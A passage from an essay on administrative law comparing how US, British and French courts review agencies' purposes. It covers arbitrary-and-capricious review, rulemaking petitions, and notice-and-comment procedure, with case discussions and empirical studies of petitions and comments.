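- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it;
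- reached a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference in view could account for it.

The rule against relying on factors that Congress did not intend agencies to consider is the closest American equivalent of improper purpose. The other tests concern how well the agency reasoned, and the road safety agency failed them. It still believed that airbags worked, yet it had never considered requiring them alone. It had also overlooked that drivers must buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working once someone has reattached it, so habit favours its use.

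Such faults can still reveal something about an agency's aims. White told the agency to bear in mind that Congress had made safety the pre-eminent factor, and an agency that overlooks an obvious way to save lives may have put something else first. As American courts generally do, the Court sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider, instead of ordering airbags. An agency committed to an outcome can return with a better explanation, but in this case the result changed. According to a later brief by the US Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986.

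Four justices thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote for them, added that a change of administration brought about by voters was a reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits, provided it stayed within the statute.

Some statutes bar an agency from considering a particular factor. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its national air quality standards for ozone and fine particles. Trucking associations and three states argued that it should have considered what the standards would cost. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Act "unambiguously bars" the agency from considering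 cost when setting them (Environmental Law Institute, 2001).

Whether an agency may consider costs depends on the statute. Sunstein notes in *Regulating Risks after ATA* (2001) that the Supreme Court left in place lower-court decisions allowing agencies to consider costs unless Congress expressly decides otherwise. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court also held that the EPA could rely only on statutory factors in declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

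### Changes of policy and contrived reasons

*State Farm* required agencies to explain a change of policy but left open how good the explanation had to be. The Supreme Court took up that question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the FCC had not punished broadcasters for isolated swear words. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it later faulted Fox for swearing on two live awards shows. An appeals court held that the FCC had not adequately justified the change.

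Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that an agency need not prove that a new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for it, and the statute must allow the new policy. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. After an election, an agency can therefore rank its statutory purposes differently without showing that the earlier ranking was wrong.

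An agency must still give its real reason for a decision. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Evidence in the resulting lawsuit showed that Ross had started to pursue the question about a week after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts found that the law allowed the question and that Ross could reasonably have chosen it on the evidence, but he sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived. The administration dropped the question as the printing deadline approached.

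Roberts accepted that officials come into office with policy preferences and that a court may not reject a decision just because an administration's priorities prompted it. Judges will look behind the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

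The French prefect lost because his real aim lay outside his powers. Ross's real aim may have been lawful, but the Court never determined what it was. It condemned the concealment, which matters to anyone contesting an agency's aims because nobody can compare a hidden aim with the statute. But the protection is limited, since Ross might well have won if he had openly given a different lawful reason and supported it with evidence.

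### Claims that an agency acted wholly outside its powers

Before the APA, courts sometimes heard suits against officials who had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers, even when no statute provided for review. A litigant who cannot use the ordinary routes may still bring such a suit, but the US Supreme Court made clear in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that it will rarely succeed.

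The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel at a private site in Texas, away from any reactor. Texas and Fasken, a landowning company, argued that the Commission had no power to license such a site. By statute, only a "party" to the licensing proceeding could seek review. The Supreme Court held that neither challenger was a party, since Texas had only submitted comments and the Commission had refused Fasken's request to join. It also held that they could not avoid the restriction by calling the licence ultra vires, or beyond the agency's powers. The Court quoted a lower court's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They succeed only if the agency exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and they are unavailable to anyone who had another adequate path to court.

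The Court did not decide whether the licence was lawful. Its test rules out almost all arguments about aims, because a broad purpose such as safety or public welfare is not a specific prohibition.

### Several purposes, or only the public interest

Improper purpose holds officials to the aim that legislators enacted, so nobody can use it to attack that aim. The truckers in *Whitman* may have believed that fully healthy air was not worth the cost of achieving it, but only Congress could give them what they wanted. The doctrine restrains a new government in the same way. In 2010 British ministers revoked the regional planning strategies that Parliament had required a year earlier. Cala Homes, a housebuilder, persuaded the High Court that ministers could not use their power to revoke strategies as a way of dismantling the whole system. The ministers then told planners to take account of their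 intention to abolish the strategies by legislation. Cala sued again and lost in May 2011. Dobson's *Threads of Steel* describes that judgment as a fine evaluation of the Padfield principles. Later that year Parliament passed the Act that allowed ministers to abolish the strategies.

The doctrine weakens when legislators list several purposes. An objector who thinks the FCC spends too much on rural networks cannot call rural service an improper purpose, because it is one of the six principles in the universal-service statute. Lord Justice Rose likewise left the weight of competing factors in aid decisions to the minister. American judges will ask whether an agency ignored one of its purposes entirely, but they give it wide latitude in balancing them. Bolinder (2026) supports this latitude, arguing that judges should decide for themselves what a statute means and then be highly deferential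 when they consider whether the agency's choice was arbitrary.

A court has even less to enforce when a statute's only stated aim is the public interest. Congress lets the FCC grant broadcasting licences when this would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and almost any aim for broadcasting fits that description. In *Padfield* the Lords could enforce the inquiry because Parliament had set up a committee to conduct one, but not a view of what milk prices the public interest required.

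Officials may also have two aims at once, one lawful and one not. Olowofoyeku thinks this was true of Pergau. Hurd wanted to avoid embarrassing the government, but Malaysia did need electricity and everyone involved knew it. A decision that serves its proper purpose does not necessarily become unlawful by also achieving something else, so a minister who can point to a genuine statutory purpose has a good chance of defending the decision despite the other aim.

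### Do judges supply the purpose themselves?

In a November 2011 lecture, Jonathan Sumption, a barrister about to join the UK Supreme Court, argued that judges were making political decisions and presenting them as law. Pergau was one of his main examples. UK Human Rights Blog's *One of the “great unspoken problems” about human rights law* (2011) quotes his argument that the judges had decided the grant was "not a good idea" and then read the statute as allowing only grants that were a good idea. In his view, they had taken over a choice that belonged to the Foreign Secretary. He added that Parliament evidently disagreed with them on the merits, since it later voted the money without protest.

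Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, answered him in the London Review of Books essay *Judicial Politics*. He argued that ministers have only the powers the law gives them, and that someone must decide where those powers end. In his account, the High Court was doing a judge's ordinary work when it compared the grant with the statute and found that the grant could not promote development. Public Law for Everyone's *Lord Sumption on the limits of the judicial role* (2013) makes the related point that a legal question does not become political simply because interpreting a text raises political matters.

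Sedley is right about the principle. If ministers could decide for themselves what "development" means, Parliament's restriction on the aid budget would have little force. Parliament's later vote also fits Sedley's argument better than Sumption's, because the judgment meant the government had to ask for money outside the aid statute, and elected members then made the decision.

But the principle does not establish that the High Court read this statute correctly, and Sedley himself says nobody can know, because Hurd never appealed. Olowofoyeku's criticism is harder to answer. He argues that if Britain had paid for gas turbines, no one would have doubted that the grant was for development, so the judges let cost alone turn a development purpose into something else. Lankester's figures are the best defence of the ruling, since aid that merely cancels the extra cost of a bad choice does little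 for a country's development. Even so, a minister who took a longer view, or cared more about Malaysia's wish to diversify its energy sources, could reasonably have disagreed.

Judges have to supply more of a law's purpose themselves when the legislature has written less detail. In *Pariset* and *Padfield*, officials had bypassed a procedure that legislators had laid down, compensation in *Pariset* and an inquiry in *Padfield*, and the judges could infer the purpose from that procedure. In Pergau they had little more than the word "development". Parliament later defined sustainable development, in the International Development Act 2002, to include any development that is prudent "in the opinion of the Secretary of State", which gives much of the judgment back to the minister.

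## Petitions for rulemaking since 1946

Judges who review an official's purpose need a decision to review. In *Padfield* they reviewed a minister's refusal, and in the Pergau case a grant of aid. A person who thinks an agency should take up something it has never considered has no decision to challenge. Since 1946 the APA has let that person get one by filing a rulemaking petition, a formal request that an agency issue, amend or repeal a rule.

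### What the APA promises a petitioner

The right to petition comes from one sentence of the APA, section 553(e), which requires every agency to let any "interested person" petition for "the issuance, amendment, or repeal of a rule". Section 555(b) requires the agency to deal with matters people bring to it "within a reasonable time". If the agency refuses a petition, section 555(e) requires it to notify the petitioner promptly. The notice must include a "brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the agency is repeating an earlier refusal or the reason is self-explanatory.

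The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020) traces this wording to a compromise. Conservatives in Congress wanted people to be able to take grievances directly to New Deal agencies, while supporters of those agencies feared endless demands. In 1939 a lawyer for the Securities and Exchange Commission told a House committee that, under an earlier bill, the Commission might spend months or years re-examining its rules for anyone who claimed to be affected by them. The enacted version lets almost anyone petition, but requires the agency only to consider the petition and answer it.

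Congress did not say who counts as an "interested person". The Attorney General's manual of 1947 advised that an agency could restrict petitions to people whose interests the rule affects or would affect. The right to petition applies to independent commissions as well as executive departments. Because the APA defines a rule broadly, the right also covers policy statements and other guidance, including documents in which an agency announces its priorities.

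A successful petition only starts the rulemaking process. The agency must still follow the usual procedure for the kind of rule it is considering, which often means publishing a proposal and taking comments, and the final rule may differ from what the petitioner requested.

### Suits over delay

People who want an agency to act usually have to petition before they can sue. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists asked the courts to make the Interior Department ban off-road vehicles from land that Congress had told it to protect. The Supreme Court agreed that the department had to protect the land, but held that no court could order a ban because Congress had left the method to the department. *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law* (Shapiro, 2019) explains that a court can compel a rule only if Congress specifically required one or the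 agency has unlawfully refused a petition. A court can also compel an overdue answer to a petition, because the APA requires agencies to answer.

To decide whether an answer is overdue, most courts use six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, or *TRAC*, a 1984 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies:

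- a "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take;
- a timetable in the statute may show what is reasonable;
- delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation;
- the court should consider whether speeding up one matter would hold back others of higher or competing priority;
- it should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how much;
- it need not find any impropriety behind the delay.

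No court has settled how much each factor counts, and Shapiro quotes another scholar's complaint that judges can use the factors to support virtually any conclusion. Judges tend to accept an agency's claim that it is busy until so many years have passed that the claim is no longer credible. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit found it unreasonable to leave a petition unanswered for more than six years. Even when a court finds a delay unreasonable, it will often ask for a schedule instead of ordering an immediate answer.

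Suits over delayed responses to petitions are uncommon. In a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Jason Schwartz and Richard Revesz found that when a petitioner threatens to sue over a long delay, the agency often denies the petition and the petitioner drops the case.

### Suits over denial

A petitioner can ask a court to find an agency's refusal arbitrary, but judges review refusals much less strictly than they review rules. The D.C. Circuit's *Exhaustless, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2020) is a typical example. Exhaustless had developed an algorithm-based product for reducing flight delays, and in 2018 it petitioned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to adopt it at New York's three largest airports in place of the existing limits on congestion. The company argued that its system would give market competition a bigger role, an aim Congress has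 declared to be in the public interest.

The FAA's regulations allow it to dismiss a petition that raises no immediate safety concern or that it cannot address because of "other priorities and resource constraints". The FAA denied this petition in a two-page order, saying that it raised no such concern and did not meet the criteria for rulemaking, given the agency's current priorities. The court upheld the denial, calling its review "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". It added that the denials it had reversed typically involved grave threats to health and safety. It found the petition's warning of a security risk to queuing aircraft too vague to require a factual rebuttal.

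Exhaustless was in effect asking the FAA to give competition more weight among its aims. The court considered only whether the agency had offered an acceptable reason for not taking up that question, not whether it had given competition enough weight.

Shapiro gives two explanations for this deference. A court reviewing a finished rule has a large record to search for errors, but a court reviewing the denial of a petition may have only the petition and the agency's letter. Judges also believe that an elected administration should decide how to use its staff.

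Petitioners do better when the agency has made a legal mistake. The best-known example is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the agency wrongly denied having power over greenhouse gases. A petitioner can also win where Congress has told the agency what to examine. *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight* (Savitz 2025) describes a 2022 case in which the environmental group Sea Shepherd sought a ban on imports of fish that New Zealand's fleets caught with gill nets or trawls in the range of the critically endangered Māui dolphin. By statute, the government must ban imports of fish caught with technology that kills ocean mammals "in excess of United States standards". Officials had denied the petition because they considered New Zealand's protections comparable. The court found that they had skipped required factors and wrongly assumed that electronic monitoring covered every boat, and it ordered a temporary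 ban.

### Does a rejected petitioner have a right to sue?

Before a federal court will hear any of these arguments, the plaintiff must show standing, which means a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Farm Sanctuary v. US Department of Agriculture* (2023), animal-welfare groups had asked the department to stop the slaughter of pigs that could no longer walk, as it had already done for cattle. The department refused, and a federal court in New York held that the refusal had not injured the groups because it left things as they were. In 2022 the same court had ruled that groups seeking rules on the humane handling of poultry also lacked standing. Some of their members drove more than an hour to buy humanely slaughtered birds and could not always get them, but the court considered any injury too remote.

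Savitz argues that these courts confused challenges to rules with challenges to refused petitions. Many people can object to a rule, so judges have reason to ask who is hurt enough to sue. But a refused petition is a decision on one applicant's request, much like a refusal of disability benefits, and nobody doubts that a rejected benefits applicant may sue. On this view, the refusal itself is the injury, and standing should be nearly automatic.

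The analogy is imperfect because a benefits applicant wants money for herself, while a petitioner usually wants a rule that will bind other people. Anyone could also acquire a right to sue by first writing to the agency. Savitz answers that few would bother to use petitions to evade the ordinary limits on standing, because review is so deferential and a win usually brings only reconsideration or the start of a rulemaking.

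That answer also shows how little her reform might change. In both animal-welfare cases, the court added that the groups would have lost anyway. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) did have standing in a 2023 case about the definition of corrosive waste. It argued that the EPA had misread an encyclopedia entry when it wrote the definition in 1980. The D.C. Circuit ruled that it was too late to challenge the original reading, and upheld the EPA's denial of the petition with a deference it described as "akin to nonreviewability". Savitz's stronger point is that a petition is the only formal way to make an agency consider that the facts behind an old rule have changed, and that nobody can sue over a denial if the petitioner cannot.

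### What happened to 290 petitions

Court cases show only the petitions that someone had the money to fight over. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, instead collected every petition he could find that three agencies received from 2000 to partway through 2016. Of the 290 he found, 160 went to the federal road safety agency, 90 to the Food Safety and Inspection Service, and 40 to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

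Businesses and their associations filed 170 of the 290 petitions in the study. The agencies gave no recorded answer to 115 petitions, though some of these may still have been under consideration when the study ended. They granted 63, which was 36% of the 175 they answered and about 22% of the total. Only 40 petitions, about 14% of the total, led to a final rule during the study, although some of the later grants may have produced one since.

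Half of the answers came within 573 days and a quarter within 264, but one petitioner waited almost ten and a half years. Success also varied by petitioner and type of request. The following table covers 289 of the petitions. A "substantive" petition sought a real change of policy, while a technical one sought an adjustment consistent with how the programme already worked.

| Petitioner | Petitions | Share that were substantive | Estimated chance of a grant, once answered |
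|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 41 | 80% | 20% |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 94% | 34% |
| Single businesses | 98 | 49% | 34% |
| Industry associations | 72 | 54% | 52% |

Business petitioners as a whole succeeded more often than others (41% against 28%), but Walters doubts that they controlled the agencies. Public interest groups did about as well as single companies, and their grants tended to come sooner, though that comparison rests on only 11 granted petitions. Other things being equal, a substantive request was about 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than a technical one, and a request to loosen regulation was about 17 points more likely to succeed than one to tighten it. Individuals or public interest groups seeking substantive new protection had about a 16% chance of a grant.

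Walters concludes that agencies use petitions mainly to repair existing rules and largely ignore ambitious ones. In a typical business petition, carmakers asked in 2007 for more flexibility in testing airbags, because they had to use child seats from an official list and manufacturers had stopped making those seats. One exception is the petition of Justine May, whose motorhome's tyres kept blowing out under the weight of its fittings. In January 2000 she asked the road safety agency to make manufacturers disclose how much their vehicles could carry, and the agency issued a rule in December 2007.

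These figures are discouraging for someone who disputes an agency's aims, since the requests most likely to succeed leave those aims alone. But the figures do not prove that agencies rejected good ideas for being ambitious. A large change needs more evidence than a small correction, and Walters recorded what each petition asked for but not how well it was argued.

### The FCC, endangered species and the EPA

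Petitions have more influence at some other agencies. Walters reports that David Nixon found about half of all rulemakings at the FCC begin with a granted petition. Established organisations had a clear advantage in getting the FCC to accept their proposals, so its agenda may favour their ideas. Nixon did not follow the petitions after they were granted or judge how much the resulting changes mattered.

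Eric Biber and Berry Brosi studied petitions to protect species under the Endangered Species Act and found that the species outsiders proposed were at least as deserving of protection as those the Fish and Wildlife Service chose itself. Congress had made these petitions unusually easy to act on. The government must decide, within 90 days if practicable, whether a petition presents substantial scientific information that listing may be warranted. If it does, the government must promptly review the species. Whether a petition meets that standard is a narrow question about evidence, and Biber and Brosi accept that petitions may be less useful where decisions are more complex.

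The EPA is harder to assess because, as Walters found, it kept no full record of its petitions. PEER's *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions* reports, from agency documents, that one branch of the EPA had fully addressed less than 5% of the petitions it received over 30 years. PEER is a critic of the agency and the figure covers only one branch, but it suggests that the three agencies Walters studied may not be the slowest.

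The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) found in 1986 that few agencies had sound practices for handling petitions or answered them promptly. Its *Petitions for Rulemaking* (Recommendation 2014-6) found that even in 2014 few agencies had official procedures, and that some staff did not know their own agency's procedures. It urged agencies to set a target time for answering petitions, such as 6, 12 or 18 months, and to publish a log of petitions at least twice a year. It also told them not to "reflexively cite only resource constraints or competing priorities" when they deny a petition.

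Agencies may ignore that advice, but Congress can impose similar duties by statute. It has required the agency that regulates truck and bus safety to publish summaries of the petitions it receives, rank them by their likely effect on safety and respond within 180 days.

### Chlorpyrifos

The long dispute over chlorpyrifos shows what a petition can do when Congress has set a firm standard. Farmers have used this insecticide on many crops, including soybeans, fruit trees and broccoli, and researchers have linked it to brain damage in children. The EPA sets a limit, called a tolerance, on how much of a pesticide may remain on each food, and revoking a tolerance effectively bans using the pesticide on that crop. In 2007, according to the farming magazine The Peanut Grower, the Pesticide Action Network and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance,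 arguing that none was safe.

By statute, the EPA may leave a tolerance in place only if it determines that the tolerance is safe, and it must modify or revoke one that is not. It could delay its answer about chlorpyrifos, but it could not lawfully decide that food safety mattered less than its other projects. The FAA, by contrast, could tell Exhaustless that it had more urgent work and leave its policy unchanged.

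In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in San Francisco, called the EPA's delay "egregious" and ordered the agency to respond, according to Walters. The EPA denied the petition in 2017, and the petitioners' side went back to court. The Ninth Circuit eventually ordered a final rule, and in August 2021 the EPA revoked all the tolerances, 14 years after the petition.

In 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, overturned the ban because the EPA had not considered modifying some tolerances instead of revoking them all. In 2020 the agency had itself identified 11 crop uses whose tolerances it might modify. The EPA confirmed that the old tolerances were back in effect and that farmers could use the insecticide again, subject to state restrictions. On 2 December 2024 it proposed to revoke every tolerance except those for the 11 crops (EPA, 2024).

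Those crops had accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used in farming from 2014 to 2018, according to the trade publication Agriculture Dive. Manufacturers had also agreed, from 2022, to stop producing it for other crops. The petitioners therefore won much of what they wanted, but long after they had wanted it. The law that gave their petition its force also helped their opponents, because it told the EPA to "modify or revoke" unsafe tolerances, and the Eighth Circuit required the agency to consider modifying them as well as revoking them.

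### Can an agency always plead other priorities?

A petition is the only tool covered here that lets a citizen put a new matter on a federal agency's agenda and demand a reasoned answer. A library that thinks the FCC spends too much on rural telephone networks could petition for a rule that moves money to libraries. Unlike a complainant to a British ombudsman, the library would not have to show that anyone had mishandled its case.

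The library's chances depend on what it disputes. The FCC could not grant a request to abandon universal service, because Congress enacted that purpose. If the FCC refused a request because it misread the statute, a court could correct the mistake. If the library wanted only a clearer application form, Walters's findings suggest it would have a fair chance. But its real complaint is about how the FCC ranks its purposes, and the FCC could reply that it has more pressing work. The FCC would be ranking its purposes again by giving that reply, which judges rarely question.

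Shapiro thinks that when an agency cites other priorities for not regulating, courts should demand a more detailed explanation and check that those priorities serve the agency's statutory mandate. He argues that a statute limits what an agency may do and also sets a minimum of protection it must provide. He suspects that some administrations cite "other priorities" to hide a decision not to regulate at all, and he cites a count of 67 deregulatory actions and only three regulatory ones by federal agencies in 2017.

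Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, by contrast, argue that *Massachusetts v. EPA* cannot mean that every reason for refusing a petition must come from the statute, since an agency could then never cite a lack of resources. Shapiro accepts that agencies must set priorities and asks only that judges test the explanation. This is reasonable for an agency whose main task is to protect people from a particular danger. It would help the library less, because the universal-service statute sets no minimum that a judge could use to decide how much of the fund libraries should get.

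Stricter review would also help petitioners, who in Walters's data were usually businesses. In May 2017 a group of electric utilities asked the EPA to reconsider its coal ash storage rules, which the agency had tightened two years earlier after a series of spills. The agency's new leadership granted the petition in four months and by July 2018 had signed a final rule easing the requirements. The officials who received the petition already wanted to do what it asked, so no court had to order them to answer.

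## Notice and comment since 1946

Notice and comment lets citizens object to a rule before an agency adopts it, whether a citizen petitioned for the rule or the agency's own staff proposed it. Commenters don't need a lawyer or have to show that the rule would harm them personally, so this is probably the easiest of the legal tools to use. It is less clear how far an agency has to engage with a comment about its aims.

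### The steps in section 553

The procedure takes up about a page of the APA, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Under section 553(b), the agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must explain how the public can take part, identify the law that authorises the rule, and give either the proposed terms or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". An agency could therefore ask the public an open question about priorities before drafting anything.

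Under section 553(c), the agency must then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". It may also hold a hearing but usually doesn't have to. Agencies typically allow 30 days for comments, according to Corcoran's *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2023). After considering the relevant material, the agency must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Most rules cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

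In this text, Congress invited "views", so people can submit opinions about a rule's aims as well as facts. It also required a statement of "purpose", so agencies must put in writing what each rule is for, which gives objectors a definite aim to dispute.

Congress also made large exceptions. Section 553 does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. An agency can skip notice and comment for interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about its own internal procedures. It can also skip them if it finds for "good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publishes its reasons with the rule.

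Some of these exceptions cover decisions that are largely about aims. An agency that announces its enforcement priorities in a policy statement is ranking its aims, and it can do so without inviting public comment. An agency that awards grants likewise has to decide which of several deserving groups comes first.

### Smoked whitefish and the duty to answer

Congress did not say how fully an agency must explain a rule or what it must show commenters. Courts set both requirements in the 1970s.

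In 1969 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that processors heat all smoked fish to 180°F for at least 30 minutes, with 3.5% salt, to guard against botulism. A trade association suggested 150°F with 5% salt as a temporary alternative, and the FDA made that a permanent option. Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, wrote that such heat would "completely destroy the product" for some species, and asked the agency to work out separate requirements for each. The FDA replied in general terms that its requirements were the safest known, and never said whether a processor could meet them and still sell whitefish.

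The government later sued the company for ignoring the rule. By then the company could point out that only eight cases of botulism from hot-smoked whitefish had been reported between 1899 and 1964. All eight occurred in 1960 or 1963 and involved vacuum-packed fish, and the industry had since stopped vacuum packing.

In *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New York, held the FDA's rule invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed. The court accepted that the FDA had the power to make such a rule, because Congress's overriding purpose was to protect public health. But the agency had made two procedural mistakes. It had not disclosed the scientific studies it relied on, and Judge Murray Gurfein observed that nobody can comment on a paper they have not been allowed to read. The agency had also left "vital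 questions" from the comments completely unanswered.

One of those questions was whether the FDA had recognised that its rule might end the whitefish trade and had decided that health should prevail anyway. Gurfein thought that regulators should bear in mind the world's need for food. He accepted that an overwhelming public interest could justify putting health first, but the FDA had to say that it was doing so.

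In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court warned judges that they generally may not demand more procedure than section 553 requires. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that the duty to disclose data had a "shaky legal foundation" because it does not appear in the statute's text. Courts have nevertheless kept both duties, and agencies now write at length to satisfy them. Caputo cites a recent national air quality standard for fine particles. The EPA took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble as the "concise general statement" that section 553 requires.

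The Supreme Court strictly enforced the duty to respond to comments in *Ohio v. EPA*. The EPA had written a plan to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts from one state into another, and commenters asked what would happen if some states dropped out. The EPA added a provision that the plan would continue for the remaining states, but it did not explain why the same cuts would still be appropriate with fewer states, according to a summary of the ruling by Oyez, a Supreme Court archive. On 27 June 2024 the Court voted 5 to 4 to suspend the plan while the litigation continued, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, doubted that any commenter had clearly raised the point.

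The unanswered question in *Ohio* was about means, since nobody disputed that the EPA should reduce drifting pollution. But the decision rewards anyone who can afford to raise many possible problems and hope the agency misses one. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin 2025) cites research in which well-resourced groups filed massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

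### How far a final rule can move

Courts also limit how much an agency can change a rule after reading the comments. The final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which usually means that interested people should have been able to anticipate the change. Otherwise the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

The fish rule illustrates the idea, although the Second Circuit did not apply the test to it. Someone who read a proposal about heat and salt could expect the FDA to adjust the two together. If the agency had banned smoked fish, a processor who had commented only on temperatures would have had a strong complaint.

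The test protects people from surprises, but it makes it harder for an agency to accept objections to a rule's aims. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, explains that an agency has good reason to settle the important choices before it publishes anything, since a large change later means starting again. The agency can then easily make technical corrections in response to comments, but objections to the rule's whole approach come too late. Before publishing a proposal, agencies consult regulated companies more than others because the companies have information and the agencies will need their cooperation.

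### Does an agency have to answer a comment about values?

Agencies need to respond only to "significant" comments. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit described these as comments that raise points relevant to the decision and would require a change in the rule if adopted. An agency can ignore pure speculation that discloses no "factual or policy basis".

Under that wording, an objection to an aim can be significant, depending on what the objector disputes. A comment that Congress chose the wrong purpose is irrelevant because the agency cannot act on it. In Mendelson's example, even widespread affection for polar bears may have no bearing on whether to list them as threatened, because the Endangered Species Act requires that decision to rest "solely" on the best available data. But if Congress left an agency to balance several purposes, a reasoned argument for a different balance is relevant and could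 change the rule. An argument that the agency has misread the statute is relevant too.

Mendelson argues that agencies discount such comments in practice. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed to keep jet skis out of most of Assateague, a national seashore in Maryland and Virginia, but to allow them in two areas near towns. Of the about 7,600 comments it received, 7,264 asked for a complete ban. The Park Service discussed safety, crowding and other technical matters in its final rule, but it did not engage with the demand for a ban. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission set standards for infant bath seats, it did not reply to commenters who argued for a ban because more choice for parents was not worth the risk of drowning.

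Mendelson attributes this partly to the courts. Judges look for a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made, so an agency that ignores a scientific objection may lose its rule. She found no decision in which a court had annulled a rule because the agency ignored the public's value preferences. *Nova Scotia* comes close, but the company in that case had tied its objection to a factual claim about what heat does to whitefish. A library that wants more of the universal-service fund would be wise to tie its objection to facts too, by showing what its readers lose under the FCC's current division of the money.

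Some agencies have taken opinions seriously. In 1997 the road safety agency considered whether to let dealers install switches that turn airbags off. Nearly all of the roughly 600 members of the public who commented wanted the switches available to anyone, as a matter of personal choice. The agency believed the commenters had misjudged the danger, so it convened focus groups, then restricted the switches and ran a public information campaign. In 2000 the Department of Agriculture banned the irradiation of food sold as organic and wrote that it did so "based solely on consumer preference", as shown in the comments.

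Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, reply that comments are not votes. An election counts every preference, however casually a voter formed it, but an agency has to justify a rule with evidence and reasons that fit its statute. They distinguish between preferences that people form on the spot or adopt from a group they trust, and preferences that people form after learning the facts and hearing the other side. Mass email campaigns mostly collect preferences that people adopt from a group. The organisers choose facts to persuade, and often frame a complicated choice as all or nothing.

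Such comments also don't reliably measure public opinion. Farina and her coauthors cite the political scientist Stuart Shulman, who found that over half the emails in two large rulemakings came from people who had submitted more than one form comment. Some had submitted more than 300. People may also change their minds when they learn more. In one experiment, most participants at first wanted to cut foreign aid, but a majority favoured increasing it after learning how small a share of the budget it was and discussing the question.

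Farina and her coauthors add that a flood of comments still reaches the agency's political leaders, who can give it whatever weight its political force deserves. They think the commenters in several of the disputes Mendelson describes, including the one over snowmobiles in national parks, lost because the President's administration held different values, not because career staff had ignored them.

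In *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), Mendelson, who had never asked agencies to count votes, answers that preferences in comments are usually far more specific to the issue than anything officials can infer from elections. In *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), she accepts that a statute may require other factors to prevail over public preferences, but maintains that an agency should still acknowledge and answer them, even briefly.

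The two sides are closer than they appear. Farina and her coauthors are persuasive about form letters, because an agency that followed such letters would reward whichever group had the longest mailing list. But their objection has little force against one person who understands the choice and explains why an agency should give more weight to quiet on a beach or to a child's safety in the bath. They themselves want agencies to explain why some values take priority over others, which an agency can hardly do well if it answers only technical comments.

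### Who comments, and what changes

Most rules attract little attention. Corcoran cites a count in which 42 rules issued by fourteen agencies in 1996 drew an average of 33 comments each. Most comments on ordinary rules come from businesses. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules from four agencies, leaving out any with more than 200 comments. Mendelson reports that business interests supplied over 57% of the comments in their study and public interest groups supplied 6%.

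Comments do seem to affect the rules. In a separate study of routine rulemakings, Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies revised their final rules in response to comments. The joint study found that agencies responded more to businesses than to others, and that better information in the businesses' comments did not explain the difference. The Yackees had to judge information by rough measures, such as whether a comment was longer than a page or included supporting documents.

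Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar coded the arguments in comments on three rulemakings, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Election Commission and the Treasury. He found that the sophistication of a comment, rather than the identity of its author, predicted whether the agency adopted its suggestions. Since organised groups write sophisticated comments much more often than individuals do, they can have more influence even if officials are not biased in their favour. Cuéllar also found that nearly all comments from laypeople raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, so irrelevance does not explain their disadvantage.

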